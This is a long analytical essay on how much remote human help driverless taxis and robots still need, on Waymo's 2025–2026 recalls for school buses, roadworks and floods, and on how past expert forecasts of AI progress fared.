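Waymo says that its agents advise and do not drive. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the agents are remote drivers "in a very real sense", although they aren't full teleoperators. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares them to air traffic controllers.

Waymo's description has some outside support. TÜV SÜD, a safety auditor, examined the programme in 2025 and concluded that it followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance. Waymo does have a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

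Tesla gives its remote staff more control. In its reply to Markey, Tesla wrote that they can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards and change its path. As a last resort, they can drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, but they may take control only when it is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour. Tesla describes such cases as rare but gives no number. Some companies rely on teleoperation more openly, including the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide, according to Changing Lanes.

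Whether a person advises the car or drives it matters for licensing and liability. It matters less for judging whether the car has common sense, because a person can interpret the scene without touching the controls. An agent who tells the car which lane the cones close has done this, even though the software still steers. An agent who only confirms a plan the software had already chosen contributes much less. Koopman's description therefore fits the hardest cases reasonably well, and Waymo's fits almost all of the driving.

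A taxi that sometimes needs human advice can still qualify as Level 4, because it can pull over by itself and wait for that advice. Two Level 4 services could therefore need very different amounts of human help to finish their trips.

### What the companies did not disclose

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. He asked how often their remote staff helped vehicles, and in what share of cases the help changed the vehicle's plan. Markey's office reports that none of the seven disclosed how often their staff helped. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that he then asked NHTSA to investigate and began work on legislation.

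The companies gave reasons for keeping the figures private. Waymo called them trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility wrote that companies count such sessions in different ways, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the cars resolve the "vast majority" before an agent answers and may send a request even when they could confidently continue.

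These are good objections to publishing a bare count of requests, but poor reasons to withhold the share of answers that changed a car's plan. Markey had also requested that figure, and it would exclude both kinds of unnecessary request. The commercial objection is more understandable, but withholding the figures leaves outsiders unable to check how autonomous the services are.

Waymo wrote that its requests per mile have fallen "materially", but gave no figures. Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by early 2026. This suggests real progress with obstacles, but it doesn't show whether total interactions per mile fell. For example, if there were 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, the total could have fallen to about 11, with the other kinds steady at 10, or stayed at 100, with the other kinds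 rising from 10 to 94.

Markey's report also criticises Waymo because about half of its agents are in the Philippines and hold local driving licences instead of American ones. That may well affect the quality of their advice, but an agent's location makes no difference to an estimate of how much a car understands. The report's best evidence that advice can be harmful is a case in which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

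### Cruise's help rate in 2023

Cruise is the one company that has disclosed how often its cars needed human help. Its figures are three years old, and it released them only after press reports that its workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise confirmed that its cars began a remote assistance session every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said these sessions took up 2% to 4% of the time the cars spent in driverless mode.

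Vogt explained that the software opened a session before it was certain of needing help, so the cars often resolved the problem before anyone looked (reprinted in Newsio, 2023). Many other sessions were requests for confirmation that took a few seconds. The cars therefore got real help less often than once every four or five miles, but Cruise did not publish the actual rate.

*Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argued that requests for human help a few times an hour were "not about safety" and did not hurt the business. This is reasonable, since a car that requests help too often may be safer than one that requests it too seldom, and the staff cost can be small. But a car that needs help a few times an hour is still far from being able to handle a city by itself.

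### Why the number of staff does not give the help rate

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Cruise had one for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* called Waymo's figure a clue to how often its cars need help, but the two ratios aren't enough to conclude that Waymo's cars needed help less than half as often as Cruise's.

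The clue is weak because staffing also depends on how long each answer takes and how much of their time agents spend waiting. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so there were about 340 miles of driving for each agent-hour. The distance between answers is then

miles between answers = 340 × t / u,

where t is the average time per answer in hours and u is the share of their time that agents spend answering. Waymo has published neither t nor u. The table uses invented values for them.

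| Share of time spent answering (u) | Time per answer (t) | Miles between answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 30 seconds | 6 |
| 20% | 1 minute | 28 |
| 5% | 3 minutes | 340 |

All three rows have the same number of agents and cars, but the help rate differs by a factor of 60. Low values of u are plausible, because a company has to staff for the busiest moments and some of Waymo's agents mainly handle emergencies. Agents also do jobs unrelated to driving, such as checking whether a car is clean.

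The number of agents limits how much human help the cars can get. Assuming Waymo's cars average 15 miles an hour when driving, they are on the road for about 267,000 hours a week. If every agent were always busy, human help would take up about 4.4% of that time. The true share must be lower, perhaps far lower. But because the limit is slightly above the 2% to 4% that Cruise reported, the staffing figures alone are not enough to conclude that Waymo's cars in 2026 needed less human time than Cruise's did in 2023.

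### Robots in warehouses and factories

Robot companies publish hours worked and objects moved more readily than they publish how often people had to step in. An exception is *Stow* (2025), which describes a robot that packs goods into fabric shelves in a large working warehouse. Human observers checked the outcome of 100,000 consecutive attempts:

- In 85.9% of attempts, the robot put the item in the right place without causing a problem.
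- In 9.3%, the item did not go in, but the robot kept hold of it and sent it back for another try.
- In 4.8%, something went wrong that somebody should put right. Usually an item had fallen on the floor, and in 0.24% of all attempts the robot had damaged something.

In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, nearly as many as the 243 for human workers on the same floor. If defects were as common that month as in the 100,000 attempts, each robot left about 13 problems an hour, or one every five minutes. Not all of these problems need a person right away, because an item on the floor can often wait, but their hourly rate is much more useful than the success rate for estimating how much human work the robot creates. Without the ability to hang on to an item and try again, the robot would have left about three times as many problems.

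The warehouse team did a lot to adapt the workplace to the robot. Conveyors bring it one item at a time under bright, constant light, and a separate machine pulls aside the elastic bands that hold goods in place. The gripper has its own small conveyor belts to push items in. Engineers also computed about 300,000 arm movements in advance. The researchers write that the design of the robot's body "makes this problem tractable".

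They could not arrange the goods or the clutter already on the shelves. The robot succeeded 91% of the time when there was free space for the item, but only 67% when it first had to push other things aside. The second task is closer to what a household robot faces in a full cupboard, and even there the robot had help from a purpose-built metal plank.

Humanoid robots are supposed to need less special equipment because they can use workplaces built for people. Two of Figure's older robots worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina (Assembly Magazine, 2025). Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they worked for more than 1,250 hours and handled more than 90,000 parts. Their only task was to take sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and place them on a welding fixture, to within 5 millimetres.

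The company set three targets. Each load of three parts should take 84 seconds, more than 99% of loads in a shift should be correct, and a person should never have to pause or reset the robot. The company did not say how often the robots met these targets. The totals work out to about 24 loads an hour, compared with 43 at the target pace. The robots may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the production line, so the lower rate doesn't show that they were slow.

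The accuracy target is less demanding than it sounds. A robot that got exactly 99% of 30,000 loads right would get 300 wrong, or more than two in every ten-hour shift. If it could not correct those errors itself, it would meet or narrowly miss the accuracy target and still need a person twice a day. Without the count of interventions, outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

Figure's next robot will have a less predictable job at the same plant. Torka says in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that parts will arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot will arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. This tests manipulation better than loading the same three parts repeatedly, but the trolley, the parts and the collection point are still known in advance.

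### A household robot with a person inside, so to speak

The American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, at a price of $20,000. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot, a remote operator controlled it for every task, watching the home through the robot's cameras (DroneXL (2025)). Remote operators would also partly control the first robots in customers' homes, which would provide training data from a variety of homes, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

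1X planned to deliver its NEO robot by the end of 2026, OODA Loop reports. Owners can schedule a session with a company expert for chores that NEO can't do by itself, but 1X had not specified which chores, according to Notebookcheck. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes NEO's new hands, which can sense touch and control their grip, but concludes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

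A teleoperated robot unloading a dishwasher provides good evidence of what its arms and hands can do, but none about its own intelligence. The sessions could still help train more capable software, as Motional's agents' answers do for its cars. If so, customers should need fewer teleoperated appointments over time, and 1X could publish the trend.

### Interventions at a stated level of safety

*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, which Amazon researchers presented in 2023, describes a fleet of robot arms that picked packages from piles "with minimal human intervention". That phrase could mean one intervention an hour or one a week, which shows why the field needs a number for how often people intervene.

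The natural measure for both cars and robots is the intervention rate, the number of times people help per hour of operation at a stated level of safety. Vehicle companies can also report it per 1,000 miles. An intervention occurs when a person changes what the machine does by giving it information, making a decision for it, controlling its movement or physically rescuing it. This excludes questions the software resolves alone and confirmations of a plan it would have followed anyway. It includes a roadside crew collecting a stranded taxi and a worker resetting a robot.

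Any measure of how much human help a machine needs has to include safety, because a company can reduce requests for help by accepting more accidents. Suppose a taxi fleet needs help every 100 miles and has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. If engineers change the software to request help less often, the fleet might need help only every 1,000 miles but have 3.5 injury crashes per million. The cars would look ten times more independent without being any more capable. For robots, the measure should include breakages, injuries and unfinished tasks. Reports on both cars and robots should also describe where they worked, since a robot in a fenced cell should need less help than one in a stranger's kitchen.

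When interventions vary greatly in length, counting them doesn't show how much human help a machine needs. An operator who spends 40 minutes folding laundry through NEO has intervened only once. Companies should therefore also report human minutes per hour of operation, which is the number of interventions per hour multiplied by their average length in minutes. In Stern's test, NEO needed 60 minutes of human help per hour, the same as a robot with no autonomy.

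Driverless cars can have a very low intervention rate and still depend on people in the situations that best test common sense. In the earlier invented example, a car meets a rare situation once every 10,000 miles. Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, so it would meet about 400 such situations in that time. Its agents work 11,760 hours a week, or about 29 hours for each rare situation, so they could easily interpret every one that allowed time for an answer. The software would then drive more than 99.9% of the miles alone, while people interpreted all the unfamiliar scenes. Nothing suggests that Waymo's service works like this, but its published figures can't rule it out.

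The companies could use their own records to find out whether their cars needed the human help they received. Motional's cars already send a proposed plan with a request for help, so the company can count how often an agent replaces it. Engineers could then simulate what would have happened if the car had followed its own plan. If the car would usually have got through safely, the human answers were mostly a precaution, but if it would have blocked an ambulance or driven into wet concrete, the agents were supplying understanding that it lacked.

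## Failures of driverless cars in rare situations

Individual failures test more directly than crash rates whether rare situations require common sense. A company that recalls its driverless cars in the United States has to describe the defect to NHTSA, and the description often covers what the software had detected and what it did next. Because Waymo owns its cars, it can usually carry out a recall by sending them new software. But Waymo writes its own explanations, and it has an interest in finding a narrow cause that it can fix.

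Some failures are errors of perception, where the car's software misses or misreads something in the scene, and some are errors of judgement, where it reads the scene correctly but chooses the wrong action. Other failures come from fleet operation, meaning the staff, maps and procedures behind the cars. To repair a failure, a company can narrow the operating domain so that its cars avoid the situation, write a fix for that one situation, or improve the software in a general way that should also help with situations nobody has reported yet.

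### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then left

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo came out of a side street towards a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo explained this kind of behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and move the car off to let the bus pass. The error was in the decision to move, since the car had already yielded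 to the bus. Waymo fixed this by giving waiting for a school bus priority over getting out of its way. It sent the fix to all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall in December.

Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times, but Waymo refused because it believed its updated cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what should make a company suspend operations when there is proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law.

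The incident of 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car asked a remote agent in Michigan whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The agent answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The wrong answer was a failure of fleet operation, but the car also acted on it. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned had claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) reasonably concluded that this case casts doubt on that claim.

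In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

### A city without traffic lights

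On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came at once that the agents fell behind. City officials cited nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

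A Waymo manager told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped early in the blackout but struggled by evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Remote help can work for hours and then fail once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. In an invented example, 60 agents each take a minute to answer a request, so together they handle 60 a minute. Few cars wait long if 50 requests arrive each minute, but if 70 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after an hour a new request waits ten minutes behind 600 others. Any service that relies on remote staff has a limit of this kind, and a blackout makes all the cars request help at the same time.

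Emergency workers who could have cleared the road had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and at least one emergency worker spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's crews and tow trucks collected 62 cars, and first responders had to move two more (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*). In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

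Each request was sensible by itself, so this was mainly a failure of fleet operation, but it also shows a gap in the cars' understanding. A human driver who has crossed three dark junctions realises that the power is out and isn't puzzled by the fourth. Waymo's fix was to send the cars information about regional outages, so that they would cross more decisively without having to infer the outage themselves. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. That seems right, especially as an earthquake might also cut the network the cars use to request help.

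### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's recall report, which covers 3,791 cars, leaves the cause field blank. On the facts it gives, this was a failure of judgement. Slowing down is a good compromise when the hazard might be a pothole, but it doesn't help much in deep water.

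That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It used weather controls and map changes, which restricted when and where the cars drove but did not improve their decisions when they reach floodwater. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that a month later, floodwater in Atlanta held up several Waymos, one of which needed recovery, and the company paused its service there. The restriction covered only faster roads, so it may not have applied to the streets where those cars were caught. Neither the recall report nor NHTSA's reply specifies a final remedy.

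### Freeway lanes closed for roadworks

In April 2026 six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks. On 18 May seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking closed lanes. One passenger posted that the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

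Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Phoenix cases to a failure to recognise the signs, which is a failure of perception. For the Bay Area cases, it says the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the roadworks "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the seven cars recognised the closure and drove in anyway.

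Waymo's repair included new software that recognised roadworks better, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in a work zone. The company also improved its advance information about planned closures and allowed remote agents to do more if a car entered one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Bay Area riders were due to get freeway trips back around the end of July.

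Those trips lasted a little over three months. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into roadworks despite earlier corrections (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but then withdrew from freeways in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

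Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its cars. A software fix looked complete in June, but at the end of November 2026 Waymo was still working on a remedy and had stopped carrying passengers on freeways in the meantime. Its cars still test there with trained specialists at the wheel. California wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles before they carry passengers on its freeways again.

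### What a driver knows without seeing it

Waymo filed a second recall in November, for junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand, and finished updating the cars on 6 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers summarises the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. People know that an order to stop still holds when a truck passes in front of the officer who gave it. This understanding is close to what Cremer and Whittlestone call positing unobservables, one of their three candidate canaries. Waymo had chosen an officer directing traffic as a main example of where its Gemini-trained component helps.

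The Cruise accident of October 2023 was similar. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi's software wrongly identified a side collision, after which pulling over would have been sensible, so the car pulled over and dragged her along. This was a failure of perception. A human driver who had hit somebody and could no longer see her would think to look under the car. Cruise recalled its cars the next month for a specific fix that would keep them still after a crash of this kind. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

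A third case has no published explanation. On 6 November 2026, police on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Mack Hogan, a motoring journalist, had never heard of traffic breaks when he first met one, but he understood from the swerving police car and its lights that he should slow down. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is as much social behaviour as rule-following. If the Waymo did recognise the police cars, this is the clearest example here of missing common sense.

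### What failed and how the companies repaired it

| Case | What failed | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Judgement | Specific software fix |
| School bus with remote agent, January 2026 | Fleet operation, and a car that accepted bad advice | None published |
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Mainly fleet operation | Specific fix (outage information) and new procedures |
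| Flooded road, April 2026 | Judgement | Narrower operating domain |
| Phoenix roadworks, April 2026 | Perception | Software fix and advance notice of closures |
| Bay Area roadworks, May 2026 | Perception, judgement or both | Software fix, then a narrower operating domain |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Unknown | Narrower operating domain |
| Officer's hand signals, 2026 | Probably judgement | Specific software fix |
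| Cruise accident, October 2023 | Perception | Specific software fix |

None of these repairs is clearly a general improvement. The June software comes closest because it slows a car when it detects possible roadworks, which should help with layouts the car has never encountered. Waymo may also have made broader improvements, such as training a larger network, that a recall report wouldn't necessarily mention.

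Better sensors would not have prevented several of these failures. The cars had already stopped for the school buses, and the car in the flood had detected the water. Often the software had to choose between two reasonable rules and chose badly. For example, a car should wait for a school bus but also avoid blocking it, and should clear the road after a crash unless someone is under the car. Moravec saw the same problem in the programs of his day, where each added fact could interact with all the others.

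These failures support a slightly different version of the common-sense argument. The usual premise is that engineers can't list every rare situation in advance, but any engineer would have listed school buses, floods, roadworks and dark traffic lights. The cars failed on details and combinations of things their designers already knew about. Combinations are much harder to cover by experience. The earlier example of 10,000 kinds of rare event gives about 50 million possible pairs, so a fleet could encounter every kind of event and still have missed nearly every pair.

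If specific fixes lasted, a company could make its cars reliable by fixing one failure at a time, without giving them any general understanding. The freeway fix did not last, and the school-bus incidents continued after the fix for them. But the same kind of incident can have a new cause. On 12 January, the Austin car stopped and waited, as the fix intended, until an agent misled it. Hogan expects the cars to learn from each recall, as people eventually figure these things out. But Hogan handled a traffic break correctly the first time, and the cars have not yet shown that they can do this.

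The cases are therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars lack some of an ordinary driver's common sense. But the cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the cases are weaker evidence that reliable driving requires that common sense.

### People make these mistakes too

Five other vehicles passed the Austin school bus on 12 January, four of them while the Waymo was still waiting. Education Week (2026) reports that school videos from other incidents also show human drivers passing buses alongside the driverless cars. People drive into floods so often that the US National Weather Service has a slogan against it, "Turn Around Don't Drown".

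This comparison is fair for judging safety, since people drive past stopped school buses every school day and it would be unreasonable to demand that driverless cars never do so. It is less useful for judging understanding. Someone who speeds past a school bus may know what the stop arm is for but be impatient or looking at a phone. Impatience and distraction can't explain why the Waymos stopped and then left.

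One large advantage of driverless cars is that a repair reaches all of them. Waymo installed the school-bus fix across its fleet in less than two weeks, and nobody can correct thousands of human drivers that fast. But faults spread the same way. One software release gave the whole fleet the school-bus problem, and seven cars entered closed Bay Area lanes on a single day.

### How often the cars fail

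Case reports can't show how common a failure is, because they depend on someone recording it, and successes usually go unreported. The bus in the Austin case carried several cameras. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations, which could mean that Waymos drove better there or that nobody recorded their violations.

Waymo said in May that its cars passed through roadworks more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate they made about 400,000 passages in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, and the eleven closed-lane incidents work out to one in about 36,000. This probably understates how often the cars fail at closed freeway lanes, because the incidents were all on freeways and many of the passages were probably on city streets. If only one passage in a hundred involved a closed freeway lane, the cars failed at about one in every 360 of those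 lanes. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many closed freeway lanes its cars met and avoided. Comparing the cars with human drivers would also require a count of how often people enter closed lanes.

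## Forecasts and the order in which abilities arrived

In 2016, AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by 2022, but they did not expect AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a very hard American mathematics contest, until 2050. AI had passed the Putnam standard by 2026, while no robot yet folds laundry to the standard the researchers had in mind. In November 2026, AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a much harder problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

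### What researchers expected

The 2016 forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. For each of 32 milestones, a random group of at least 24 respondents gave probabilities and years for reaching it. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years when the average reached a 50% probability.

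| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Not yet |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with ordinary robot hardware | 2024 | Not yet |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | A few years early |
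| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not due yet |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | At least 24 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose them too | 2059 | Largely met by 2026 |

The laundry question is demanding because it sets a shop employee as the standard. π0.7 can fold a shirt and Figure's robot can fold towels, but far more slowly than a shop employee. The forecast would look much better if the question had been whether a robot could fold a shirt at all. The last row is also strict, because the AI has to think of the theorems as well as prove them, and whether it thought of them is harder to judge.

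In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay looking back at the survey, Alexander joked that the only people to foresee the AI revolution were the 352 experts who had been asked about it. The experts deserve that credit for language, but they predicted progress in mathematics decades too late and in handling objects too early, so they got the order wrong. Moravec's paradox had been in print for 28 years when the survey was done, and their forecasts for laundry and mathematics contradicted it.

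In October 2023, Grace and colleagues put similar questions to a much larger group, 2,778 of whom replied (15% of those reached). This time a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. The forecast for the Putnam had moved to 2033 or earlier. Only six of the 39 tasks had a median more than ten years away. One was a physical task, installing the wiring in a new house. Two others were proving publishable theorems and solving a famous open problem without further human input. The wiring comes before both in a chart that appears to run from earliest to latest. So, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, researchers still thought an electrician's work would be easier to automate than a research mathematician's.

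A newer panel also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveyed 339 experts, whose median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in 2026. One event can't refute a 60% forecast, but few people who expected a proof that soon would have given such a low figure for 2040.

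Programming is a similar case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the same panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks. Long-range forecasts can change greatly with the way the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents when the probability would reach a given level, and the other half what the probability would be by a given year. The first group's answers put machines that beat people at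 every task 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away.

In 2016, respondents expected AI to drive trucks by 2027 and to outperform people at every task 34 years later, in 2061. Those who had studied in Asia expected the second milestone 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America, though the two groups' dates for trucks were less than a year apart. Evidently most of these researchers did not expect driving to arrive shortly before general AI. They were wrong about a lot, so their answers are only weak evidence about whether driving is a sign that general AI is close.

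### Brooks and Musk by the same rule

Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made dated promises about self-driving since 2015. Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) quotes several of these promises from an article by Victor Luckerson in The Ringer. Brooks is a critic of Musk, so the selection is unlikely to be flattering.

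Brooks mostly predicts that something will happen no earlier than a given year, while Musk predicts that it will happen by a given year. The first kind of prediction is wrong only if the event comes early, and the second only if it comes late. A fair way to score both is to check whether each prediction was true and, if not, how many years it missed by. Scoring predictions about taxis also requires a single definition of driverless, which here is Level 4, with nobody supervising from inside the car and remote advice allowed.

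| Who | Prediction | Stated date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, 2015 | Teslas have "complete autonomy" | By 2017 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | By 2017 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas | About 2019 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas need no human attention | 2020 | Wrong |
| Brooks, 2019 | No Tesla taxis run without a safety driver | End of 2020 | Right |
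| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis go from anywhere to anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Wrong by about eight years |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right so far |
| Brooks, 2018 | A laboratory shows a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Right |

Brooks (2026) does not fully accept the sixth result. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concedes that Waymo has a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years early, but objects that it has humans in the loop. This is a reasonable complaint about how companies describe their cars, but a poor reason to excuse the missed prediction, which was about a taxi service that passengers can now hail.

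Musk and Brooks both badly misjudged when cars would drive themselves, with Musk expecting it too early and Brooks too late. Tesla had taxis running with nobody inside by mid-2026, about nine years after Musk's first date. But he probably meant customers' own cars, and that prediction has not yet come true because those cars still need a driver who pays attention. His optimism was common at the time. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that industry executives had made by 2017, and by his count all 18 that have come due failed.

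Musk's later targets were also too optimistic. In October 2025 he promised 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was promising only to double a fleet of about 30. But Brooks's verdict in January 2026 that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" already looks too harsh, since its taxis have driven nearly two million miles without an employee on board.

Brooks has a better record on robots. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he says that nobody has demonstrated a robot that can cope with the steps, clutter and narrow gaps of ordinary homes, and that the homes in humanoid videos are film sets. A few weeks later, Figure tested its robots in 30 rented homes, which counters his claim about film sets. But the test involved three chores and didn't establish that the robots could manage stairs or a stranger's mess. His remaining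 predictions are for an expensive robot that can get around a home no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

He can overstate his case here too. In January he wrote that humanoid companies' robots "have not demonstrated any practical work", although two of Figure's robots had already worked at a BMW plant.

### Driving against software on one scale

Dates for single milestones are weak evidence of how fast a field is moving. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has tried to put many kinds of task on one scale, called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

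METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))).

β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At METR's typical value of 0.6, a model succeeds on 50% of tasks as long as its horizon, 35% of those twice as long and 23% of those four times as long. METR could estimate both h and β when it had separate scores for easy and hard tasks. If it had only an overall score, it set β to 0.6 and calculated the h that would produce that score.

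For driving, METR used a different method, based on figures from a website that combines surveys and tracking apps used by Tesla owners. It calculated the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over or the system switches off, and converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures come at a constant rate and k is the average time between them, the car has a 50% chance of driving for k × ln 2 without one. An average of one disengagement an hour would give a horizon of about 42 minutes.

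Horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while Tesla's was doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows eightfold in five years, compared with more than 32,000-fold if it doubles every four months.

The driving data are weak, as METR acknowledges. Tesla owners may switch the software on only where they expect it to work, and nervous owners may take over when nothing is wrong. METR thought the bigger problem was that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish the figures needed, so the trend describes Tesla's product rather than the best that driving AI could do.

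A deeper problem with the comparison is that doubling the time horizon is a different achievement in driving than in programming, and the two may not be equally hard. An hour of driving is mostly a series of similar short decisions, so doubling the horizon just means halving the failure rate. An hour of programming, however, may depend on one plan that has to work from start to finish.

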